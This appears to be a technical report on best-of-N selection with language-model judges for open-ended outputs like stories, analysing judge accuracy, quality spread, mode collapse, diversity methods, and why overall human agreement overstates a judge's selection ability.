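# Searching for better open-ended outputs with a language model as judge

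## What it means to search with a language model as judge

A language model writes text by sampling one word, or piece of a word, at a time from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce many different texts. In a search with a language model as judge, one model, the generator, writes several candidate texts. The judge, which can be a second model or the same one under different instructions, scores or compares the candidates, and the person who made the request sees only the winner. This takes extra computing time but no retraining.

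The method is easiest to justify for mathematics and code, where software can often check whether an answer is right. It is harder to justify for open-ended outputs, such as a story, a piece of advice or a research proposal, which have no single correct answer and no automatic test of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT in which requests for such outputs made up more than half of real use.

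### Eight drafts, one kept

Suppose someone asks for a 600-word story about two brothers clearing out their dead father's garage. The generator writes eight drafts. In one the brothers argue over a lathe, in another they find a box of letters, and two end almost identically, with the brothers drinking warm beer on the driveway. The judge receives all eight drafts and a few lines on what makes a good story. It picks the sixth, and the software discards the rest.

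The drafts differ because the generator samples. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Always taking the most probable word (greedy decoding) gives essentially the same story every time, which leaves the judge nothing to choose between. Drawing words at random according to their probabilities gives variety, and raising a setting called temperature increases the chance of drawing unlikely words. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges in this role, generated its responses in a typical way. For each request, it used one greedy response and nine sampled at temperature 1.0 with the least probable words excluded.

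The procedure in the example is best-of-N, with N equal to eight: draw N outputs for one prompt, score them all, keep the highest-scoring one. Write $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the generator's distribution over responses to a prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. Then best-of-N returns

$$y_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_{i} \, r(x, y_i), \quad \text{with } y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x) \text{ drawn independently.}$$

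*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each extra draw takes about as much compute as the one before but improves the result less. Best-of-N is fairly old for the field, since *WebGPT* (2021) already used it to choose among long answers from a system that answered questions using a web browser. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the "Pro" tiers of commercial chat models often use related techniques.

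Tree search uses the judge earlier. The generator writes several openings, or several revisions of a draft, the judge scores them, and the generator continues only from the promising ones. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) applies one variant, beam search, to open-ended tasks. In each round, the judge scores partial responses and the search keeps a few of them.

### One draft at a time, or two

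A judge can work in two main ways, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that made "LLM-as-a-judge" a standard term, described both. In pointwise judging the model sees one draft and gives it a mark. In pairwise judging it sees two and names the better one, or declares a tie. (There is also listwise judging, where the model puts a whole set in order in one go.)

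Pointwise judging takes only one call per draft, but the marks are coarse. Suppose the eight drafts get 7, 7, 8, 8, 6, 8, 7 and 7 out of ten. Drafts three, four and six tie for first, and the software picks the sixth from among them at random. A finer scale may help less than expected, since a model can keep reusing a few round numbers. Zheng and colleagues add that absolute marks are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes.

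Pairwise judging forces a choice between drafts that would have received the same score, but it takes many calls to the judge. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, and N drafts make N(N−1)/2. Motwani and colleagues ran this full round robin on short fiction, using the model that wrote the stories as the judge, and kept the story that won most often. Judges may also favour whichever text comes first, so a careful user runs every pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls for eight drafts. A knockout tournament of eight drafts needs only seven comparisons, but one wrong verdict in an early round can eliminate the best draft.

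### Prompted judges and reward models

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model with instructions. According to *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), its prompt usually contains the user's request, one or more candidates, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. A user can change the criteria by adding a sentence, for example to say that they dislike sentimental endings. But the verdict may also change with things that should not matter, like the exact wording of the prompt.

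A reward model takes a request and a response and returns a single number, and its criteria come from training data. The developers collect pairs of responses in which people preferred one, $a^+$, to the other, $a^-$, and adjust the model $R$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(q, a^+) - R(q, a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $q$ is the request, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that people prefer $a^+$. If the model gives both responses the same score, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The formula uses only differences between scores for the same request, so comparing a story's score with a cover letter's is not meaningful. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which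 only compares responses to the same request.

Judges and reward models now overlap. Developers fine-tune language models for judging, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes "generative" reward models, which write a critique of the response and then derive a score from it. "Verifier" is a useful term for anything that scores candidates during search. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as any function that maps a request and a response to a number, which includes judges, reward models and programs that run tests.

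### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

Some of these verifiers are much better than others. Suppose the request had been for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One correct proof among the eight attempts would be enough, because the checker would reject any incorrect ones. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being right, eight independent attempts contain at least one correct proof 57% of the time, and the checker will find it. Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, play a similar role in programming. They are less reliable, because code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

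*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gives three properties of a good verifier. It is sound, meaning that what it accepts is right. Running it takes little work compared with producing a candidate. It is also robust under optimisation, so a generator trained to exploit it cannot keep getting false claims approved. According to the paper, proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games qualify, but human raters, reward models and judges all lose their robustness under enough optimisation pressure.

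The garage story can't be checked by running a test. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) class such cases as aesthetic, separate from factual recall and computation, on the ground that they resist objective measurement. Comparing a draft with a reference answer doesn't work either, because two good stories on the same theme may have almost no phrases in common.

Still, tasks with "no automatic check" vary. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating hard-to-verify tasks as one natural kind, and the objection seems right. One can eventually test a research proposal by doing the research, though this is slow and expensive. Parts of health advice are close to checkable. In comparing their two test domains, Motwani and colleagues note that whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects is nearly a matter of fact, while whether a story has a clear plot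 is much more a matter of opinion. A judge would probably be more reliable on the side effects.

### The generator-verifier gap

Search with a judge pays off only if the judge's pick beats what the user would have had without it. A model has a generator-verifier gap if it selects, from N draws, outputs that are better on average than a single draw. Motwani and colleagues, who call it the generation-verification gap, write it down as follows. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_{i^*}$ be the response that the model picks from its own N draws. There is a gap if, for some N,

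$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y_{i^*})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y)\big] > 0,$$

where both averages run over prompts and draws.

Suppose a panel of readers would rate the eight drafts of the story 6, 5, 6, 7, 4, 8, 6 and 6. A draft picked at random would average 6. The pointwise judge from before, which picks at random among drafts three, four and six, would average 7, a gap of one point on this prompt. A perfect judge would get 8. A judge that could only spot the worst draft, and picked at random from the other seven, would average about 6.3, so it would have a gap too. A model can therefore meet the definition without being good at judging stories.

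The choices of baseline and $Q$ in the definition both matter in practice. The average draw is easier to beat than the greedy response. Zhou and colleagues observe that the greedy response is often of higher quality than a sampled one, so they measure judges against the greedy response. In the experiments of Motwani and colleagues, a stronger language model supplies $Q$ by scoring responses against a rubric. A gap in those scores is not necessarily a gap in what readers value.

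The literature also uses the name in conflicting ways. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the gap, for any pairing of generator and verifier, as the average quality after the verifier's scores have reweighted the generator's outputs minus the average quality before. This is close to the definition above. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct minus the share for which the verifier selects a correct one. A perfect verifier makes the gap as large as possible in the first sense but reduces it to zero in the second, which is why the title of Saad-Falcon and colleagues' paper refers to shrinking it. From here on, this report uses the first sense, in which a larger gap is better.

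### The case for search as an argument

The usual reason to expect a gap is that judging is easier than making. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on AI safety, calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where filling the grid takes a lot of trial and error but checking a filled grid is trivial. Motwani and colleagues apply the idea to fiction, where a writer has to search a vast space of possible stories, while a critic only has to rank the ones they are given.

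There is something to this, but the sudoku example gives more support to search in mathematics than to search in fiction. A filled grid carries its own evidence, since anyone can go through the rows, columns and boxes. A story comes with no such certificate. Everyday experience may mislead here as well, because the tasks that people readily hand over to others tend to be the ones whose results are easy to inspect. So the slogan needs unpacking into claims that experiments can test:

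1. A generator's outputs for one prompt differ in quality.
2. The judge can tell which of them is better.
3. What the judge means by better is what people mean by it.
4. The judge's errors do not grow as search pushes harder.

Therefore search yields outputs that people find better. The sections that follow test these premises.

Searching with a judge helps only if the candidates differ in quality, a condition Song and colleagues call "improvable generation". Variety alone is not enough, because eight garage stories with eight different plots might all be equally mediocre, and then even a perfect judge adds nothing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) adds the next condition, stating that best-of-N is useful when candidates for the same prompt vary meaningfully and the selector can detect the differences. In the simplest model, the gain is the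 product of how much quality varies, how well the selector detects that variation, and a factor that grows slowly with N.

The claim that the judge can tell which draft is better differs from the claim that it shares people's standard, because judges go wrong in different ways. An erratic judge might pick draft four on one run and draft six on the next, and averaging several of its answers would help. Averaging would not help a judge that consistently picks the longer draft, because it is reliably measuring length rather than what readers care about. If both claims held without exception, the judge would rank all outputs correctly, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a reward model is optimal for best-of-N, whatever the generator. People also disagree about stories, so a judge could closely match the average reader and still choose poorly for the person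 who asked.

The claim about errors under pressure is the least obvious of the four. A small gain at N = 8 does not depend on it, but it matters if more search is to keep helping. In best-of-N nobody trains the generator to fool the judge, so all the pressure comes from the number of drafts. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to predict which answers people would prefer, and warned that for large enough N even this model would overstate how much people liked the winners. In the garage example, suppose the judge gives too much credit to closing lines that sound profound. Eight drafts may include none that score high mainly because of such a line, but eight thousand probably include several, and best-of-N keeps whichever draft scores highest.

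## How much selection can gain: judge accuracy, quality spread and number of samples

In the simplest model, the gain from search equals the spread in draft quality times the judge's accuracy times a factor that grows with the number of drafts. Both this formula and an estimate of the likely gain follow from basic probability theory.

### Tasks with a right answer

The simplest case is a task where every output is either right or wrong. Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one is right is

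$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one correct answer is 5% with one attempt, 34% with eight and 96% with 64, which is why search adds so much in mathematics and code. But generators with the same average accuracy can gain different amounts. If a generator solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is also 5%, but 64 attempts raise it only to about 50%, and more attempts add almost nothing.

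The verifier also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out that best-of-N achieves the rate above only with a perfect verifier, and they work out what happens with an imperfect one. Let $k$ be how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to land at the very top of the verifier's scores. As $N$ grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

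$$\frac{kp}{kp+(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 10$, the limit is 34%, so unlimited sampling with this verifier does about as well as eight attempts with a perfect one. The limit depends only on the extreme top of the scores, while results at small $N$ depend on the rest of the range. Two verifiers can therefore perform equally well at small $N$ but differently as $N$ grows. Dorner and colleagues saw this with Qwen and Llama models on school mathematics problems.

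### When quality comes in degrees

Stories are better or worse rather than right or wrong, so the calculation needs a distribution of quality. Assume that the quality of one generator's drafts for one prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. This is the quality spread. Assume also that the judge's scores follow a bell curve, and that their correlation with quality among drafts for the same prompt is $\rho$, the within-prompt correlation. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and write $q_i$ for the quality of draft $i$ and $s_i$ for its score. Then

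$$s_i = \rho\, q_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is random noise, unrelated to quality.

For variables related in this way, the expected quality of a draft with score $s$ is $\rho s$. A draft that scores two standard deviations above average is, on average, only $2\rho$ standard deviations better than average. Best-of-N keeps the draft with the highest score, and that score has expected value $m_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected quality is therefore $\rho\, m_N$ standard deviations above average, or in points

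$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_N .$$

Landesberg derives the same result for a spread of one.

The readers' ratings of the eight garage stories averaged 6 and had a standard deviation a little over one point. With a spread of exactly one point on the ten-point scale, the expected gains in points are:

| Number of drafts $N$ | $m_N$ (gain with a perfect judge) | Gain with $\rho = 0.27$ | Gain with $\rho = 0.7$ |
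|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.63 | 1.64 |

For other values of $N$, *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) uses Gunnar Blom's approximation for the largest of $N$ draws, $m_N \approx \Phi^{-1}\big((N-\alpha)/(N+1-2\alpha)\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\alpha$ is about 0.4. At $N = 8$ this gives 1.45, close to the exact 1.42.

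Both correlations in the table were measured by Landesberg, who found 0.27 for GPT-5 marking responses out of 100 and 0.70 for the best of five judges in a separate comparison. With eight drafts, the weaker judge would pick a story that readers rate 6.4 on average, and the stronger judge would pick one they rate 7.0. The stronger judge needs only two drafts to match the weaker judge's result with eight. The weaker judge would need about five thousand drafts to match the stronger judge's result with eight, and the bell curve would surely stop being a fair description long before that. Improving the judge is usually a better use of resources than drawing more samples.

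A perfect judge has $\rho = 1$ and gains $\sigma m_N$. Recovery, the share of this possible gain that a real judge achieves, is then

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma\, m_N}{\sigma\, m_N} = \rho,$$

whatever the number of drafts and whatever the spread. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 leaves 73% of the possible gain on the table at $N = 4$ and at $N = 64$ alike.

Landesberg's five judges fit this well. Each scored four candidates for about 500 prompts, and recovery was never more than about six percentage points from the correlation:

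| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |

In the larger test of GPT-5, with 5,000 prompts, recovery was 21.0%, against a predicted 27%. Ties are the most likely reason for the shortfall, because the formula assumes there are none, but about two-thirds of the pairs of responses received identical scores. These results are better evidence for the formula than for the judges' accuracy, because the reference scores were stored labels that, according to the paper, only approximate true quality.

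The bell curve is the weakest assumption. In an example from Landesberg, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Nearly all the possible gain depends on whether the judge picks the first, and ranking the other three correctly adds almost nothing. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) don't assume a bell curve in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. They find that a gentle form of selection, which favours high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one, helps precisely when higher scores go with smaller errors. They also find that with a misaligned judge, quality can peak at some number of samples and fall beyond it. The formula above can't produce such a fall, because it treats $\rho$ as the same at every score.

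### The winner's inflated score

Reporting the judge's own marks overstates the improvement, because selection raises the winner's score by $m_N$ standard deviations but its quality by only $\rho\, m_N$. If the judge's marks have the same average and spread as the readers' ratings, and $\rho = 0.27$, the draft the judge selects from eight gets an average of 7.4 from the judge and 6.4 from readers. The judge's marks would show an improvement of 1.4 points when the real improvement is 0.4.

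This happens even if the judge has no particular bias, because the highest of eight noisy marks is usually partly due to luck. The effect disappears only when $\rho = 1$. The 2019 paper on experimentation studies the same problem for propositions ranked by noisy estimates of their value, and shows that the true value of the selected propositions rises as the noise falls.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* describes the winner by its rank. If no two scores are equal, the best of $N$ draws ranks on average $N/(N+1)$ of the way up the generator's distribution, as ordered by the scorer. For eight draws that is the 89th percentile. This would be true even if the scorer assigned random numbers, so a judge's score that rises with $N$ is no evidence that the text got better.

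Scoring the winner again with the same judge removes random variation between runs, but not the judge's consistent errors. A different judge is a better check, though the two may share biases. The cleanest test is to have people compare the winner with a random draft without knowing which is which.

### How far apart the drafts are

Researchers have measured judge accuracy much more often than quality spread. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts and only 19% between candidates for the same prompt, so the standard deviation within a prompt was about 44% of the overall one. The spread may be even smaller in an ordinary search, because these candidates did not all come from one source. Two came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one from the same model under different instructions, and one from a much larger Llama model.

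A small spread hurts twice, because a judge's errors don't shrink when the drafts become more alike. If the judge's noise has standard deviation $\tau$ in points of quality, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\; m_N .$$

If the quality spread halves from one point to half a point, the correlation for the table's stronger judge drops from $\rho = 0.7$ to 0.44, and its gain from eight drafts drops from 1.00 to 0.31. A correlation measured on candidates from several models may therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on eight drafts from one model. In a pilot where a single generator wrote all four candidates, Landesberg found a recovery of just 2.2%. This is consistent with the argument, but the pilot had only 24 prompts.

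### Why trained models repeat themselves

The spread is probably small for today's chat models. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a large collection of documents, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This later training tends to narrow the range of answers, an effect researchers call mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same with text, their ratings reward typical wording on top of real merit. For a given prompt, let $u(y)$ be the real merit of response $y$, and let $b(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives to it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. Leaving out noise, the rating is then

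$$R(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log b(y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses whose raters had marked them equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more typical one more helpful. They did, and the estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models.

Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for straying from the base model. With the biased reward, the model that does best on this measure gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

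$$b(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1+\alpha/\beta.$$

Among responses of equal merit, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. Suppose the base model ends the garage story with warm beer on the driveway 60% of the time, with a quarrel 30% of the time and with a phone call 10% of the time, and the three endings are equally good. With $\gamma = 3$, training strengthens the preference for the familiar ending, so the trained model uses the beer ending 89% of the time, the quarrel 11% and the phone call less than 1%.

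The estimate of $\alpha$ is open to question because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and more probable, so some of the measured "bias" could be a response to real quality. The exponential factor also makes bad drafts rare, which narrows the spread of quality and raises the average. Best-of-N then adds less, because training has already done some of the selection.

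Preference training can't be the only cause of lost variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed a model through its training and found that variety fell at every stage, as the model learned first from example answers, then from preferences, and then from tasks with checkable answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, that went through the same kinds of stages. Instruct lost most of its variety in preference training. Think had already lost its variety before that, while learning from examples, and the last stage restored some of it on most tasks. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collapse isn't inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the texts they are supposed to resemble.

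### How alike the outputs are

An early benchmark, *NoveltyBench* (2025), gave a striking picture of the problem. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), which used it, the benchmark draws ten answers to a prompt at temperature 1.0, and a trained classifier groups those that amount to the same answer. Claude 3 Opus produced 2.04 distinct answers out of ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 1.94. If equivalent answers were also equally good, ten draws would be worth no more than two, and $m_N$ would fall from 1.54 to 0.56. (Generated research ideas show similar duplication.)

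The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), drew 50 answers from every model it tested to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. It turned each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, then computed a similarity between pairs of embeddings that is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The average similarity among a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82, so mixing models may add less variety than one would hope.

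Those numbers look worse than they are because Jiang and colleagues compared them with random pairs of answers, which mostly respond to different requests and have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the reported sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

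Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The metaphors are repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study includes human answers for comparison.

A more basic difficulty for search is that answers with similar content can still differ in quality. Fifty river metaphors could include three fine sentences and many limp ones, and a good judge would then be useful. These studies make a small quality spread plausible, but measuring it would require several human ratings for each of many answers to the same prompt, to separate real differences from the raters' noise.

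### The price of variety

A user can try to widen the spread, usually by raising the temperature or changing the prompt. The danger is that the average falls. According to the gain formula, a change that adds $e$ points of spread and costs $d$ points of average quality pays off only if

$$\rho\, m_N\, e > d .$$

Suppose a higher temperature increases the spread in quality by 0.3 points and lowers the average by 0.2. If a judge with a correlation of 0.7 picks from eight drafts, the selected draft improves by 0.1 points. If the correlation is 0.27, it gets slightly worse. Perhaps surprisingly, a user with a weak judge is better off with safe drafts than varied ones.

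High temperature is a crude way to vary long texts, because each improbable word can make the text incoherent. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured variety as an effective number of different responses, counting only those that scored above 95% of the average quality of ordinary sampling. With an open model from OpenAI, ordinary sampling scored 5.25 on creative writing. Temperature 3 scored 3.07 when the model chose among the ten most likely next words, and 0.44 when it chose among twenty. At temperature 5 with twenty words, the score was 0.03, so almost no stories met the quality threshold. On general chat, temperature 3 did increase variety, but only from 2.41 to about 3.5.

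Changes to the prompt work better. Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, asks the model for five responses, each with a probability, and optionally only for unlikely ones. A model that always returns the same joke when asked for one can't do so when asked for a distribution of jokes. In creative writing, this method raised variety 1.6 to 2.1 times over plain requests.

Later comparisons are less favorable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it does no better than asking for all the answers in one list, and Geng and colleagues found that a well-tuned list request often beats all the earlier methods. Verbalized sampling can also lower quality. When *Creative Priming* (2026) used it to generate 64 responses per prompt, the average judge score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The paper's own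 method has another model write varied creative prompts, called primers, and gives the generator one each time. This produced somewhat less variety than verbalized sampling but scored above plain generation on all four models tested.

Rewording the request takes even less compute. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses spread out over many more dimensions of the embedding space. The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. They don't establish how the rewording affected quality.

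Geng and colleagues get the largest increases in variety by having a random number generator make choices for the model. When asked for a story, the model first lists the decisions to make, such as setting, narrator and tone. For each decision, it writes out some options, and the random number generator picks one. Each choice shapes the next set of options, so a story set in ancient Rome may go on to involve gladiators. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 responses per request, this gave 7.1 times the variety of ordinary sampling on chat, again counting only responses that passed the quality bar. When the model was told to choose randomly from the list itself, variety on chat fell by half, because the model kept picking options near the middle.

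Developers can also change the model itself. *PRISM* (2026) trains it on deliberately varied examples with added noise. In tests with 30 stories per prompt, this improved the combination of variety and quality, though judges scored the quality. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's layers back into the trained model, which adds to the benefit of verbalized sampling.

### Whether variety improves the winner

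The clearest evidence that a more varied pool can yield a better winner comes from tasks with right answers. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary sampling mostly changes the wording and repeats the same line of reasoning. Its method steers each attempt away from internal patterns that other attempts have already used. In mathematics, science and programming, this raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, so a perfect verifier could select a right answer more often.

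Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, tested actual selection with a reward model and four small generators on five sets of reasoning problems. With 256 samples split equally among the generators, average accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 56.3% for a typical single generator. Choosing which generator's next answer to add, based on the reward model's score and agreement with the answers so far, raised accuracy to 58.1%. The method measures agreement by checking whether answers are identical, which works for numerical answers but not for open-ended outputs such as stories.

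For open-ended text, the comparisons in *Gacha Decoding*, *Creative Priming* and *PRISM* measure how varied a set of responses is and how good the responses are on average or against a threshold. They don't test whether readers prefer a judge's pick from eight varied stories to its pick from eight ordinary ones. Many of the methods also aim for responses that differ in content but not in quality. If they fully succeeded, and readers all agreed about quality, selection would gain nothing.

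Readers don't all agree, however, and this may be the best argument for variety in open-ended work. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of responses and often found them divided. Eight very different stories can be equally good on average across readers and still range from dull to wonderful for the person who asked. A judge can use that spread only if it has some information about that person's taste.

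## Why agreement with people does not show that a judge can pick the best of several

Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people. They collect responses to many requests, have people and the judge score them, and report a single figure, either the correlation between the two sets of scores or the share of pairs on which both prefer the same response. A high figure is some evidence of the judge's quality, but it includes comparisons that best-of-N never makes, such as a good answer to one question against a bad answer to another. A judge can do well on those comparisons and still be very bad at choosing among eight versions of the same story.

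### A high correlation from a judge that always picks wrong

Suppose a generator writes two garage stories, two limericks and two wedding toasts. Readers rate the stories 3.5 and 4.5, the limericks 5.5 and 6.5, and the toasts 7.5 and 8.5. The judge gives the same six marks but swaps them within each pair, so the story that readers rate 3.5 gets 4.5 and the one they rate 4.5 gets 3.5. The judge's marks have a correlation of 0.83 with the readers' ratings, which most researchers would consider strong agreement, but the judge picks the worse draft in every pair.

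To see where the 0.83 comes from, split each score into the average for its prompt and a deviation from that average. If $S_{x,i}$ is the judge's score for draft $i$ of prompt $x$, and $Q_{x,i}$ is the draft's quality, then

$$S_{x,i} = \bar S_x + s_{x,i}, \qquad Q_{x,i} = \bar Q_x + q_{x,i}.$$

The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so the covariance between scores and quality splits cleanly in two:

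$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,Q) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar S,\bar Q) + \mathrm{Cov}(s,q).$$

In the example, the first term is 2.67 and the second is −0.25. Best-of-N depends only on the second term, because all drafts for one prompt have the same $\bar S_x$, and adding the same number to every score can't change which is highest.

The within-prompt correlation $\rho$, which determines the gain from search, is the correlation between $s$ and $q$. Let $B_S$ and $B_Q$ be the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that lie between prompts, and let $r_b$ be the correlation between the prompt averages. The overall correlation is then

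$$r = r_b\sqrt{B_S B_Q} + \rho\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_Q)}.$$

When most of the variance lies between prompts, $\rho$ has very little weight in $r$. Landesberg shows that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with the judge's picks capturing none of the possible gain, all of it, or anything in between.

Agreement on pairs has a similar weakness, because easy pairs can raise the score. If half the pairs in a benchmark set a good answer against an obviously bad one and the other half are close, a judge that gets 98% of the easy pairs and 60% of the close ones right scores 79%. In the bell-curve model, a judge that is right on a share $p$ of pairs for the same prompt has $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big)$. With $p$ at 79%, the recovery is 79%, but with the 60% that applies to close drafts, it is 31%.

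Overall agreement is the right measure for some other jobs, such as ranking systems by their average scores. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a cheap judge to rank five chat systems this way over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Even the judge's raw scores put two systems in the right order 91% of the time, because errors on individual responses largely cancel in an average. In a search, the judge makes a separate decision for every prompt, so its errors don't cancel.

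### Five thousand prompts, four answers each

The judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a recovery of 21% (95% confidence interval 19% to 23%) comes from Landesberg's main study, which used 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question anonymous chat models. The judge's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but it picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of the requests, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

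Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the formula becomes roughly $r = 0.77\,r_b + 0.22\,\rho$. The judge's ability to rank answers to the same prompt therefore contributed only about 0.06 of its overall correlation of 0.47. If it had ranked those answers at random, the correlation would have been 0.41, and if it had ranked them perfectly, 0.63. Few people would guess from those two correlations that the difference in ability was so large.

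Rescaling a judge's scores can also raise the overall correlation while leaving its choices almost unchanged. Landesberg converted the scores of five judges with a fitted curve that never decreases, so that they matched the reference scores more closely. The overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (it fell by 0.3 percentage points) because such a curve keeps the answers in the same order, apart from ties.

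The judge's many ties were a large part of the problem. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible marks and tied on 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference scores. In the example with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, suppose the judge gives all four answers a mark of 85. The software then picks at random and gets 0.74 on average instead of the best answer's 0.90, so recovery on this request is zero. The overall correlation can still look fine if the judge gives lower marks on requests where all the answers are poor.

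In a subsample of 500 requests, at least two answers tied for the top mark on 99% of them. The judge seems to have mostly screened out weak answers and left the final choice to chance.

A finer scale might not fix this. In a simulation with the judge's noise held fixed, Landesberg found that rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. Twenty levels would therefore be enough if the judge spread its scores across them, but the real judge tended to give answers to the same request the same score.

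Ties also help to explain why the five judges in Landesberg's comparison differed so much in recovery:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Pairs given equal marks | Correct on the other pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 25% | 77% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 60% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 58% | 75% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 55% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 61% | 60% | 19% |

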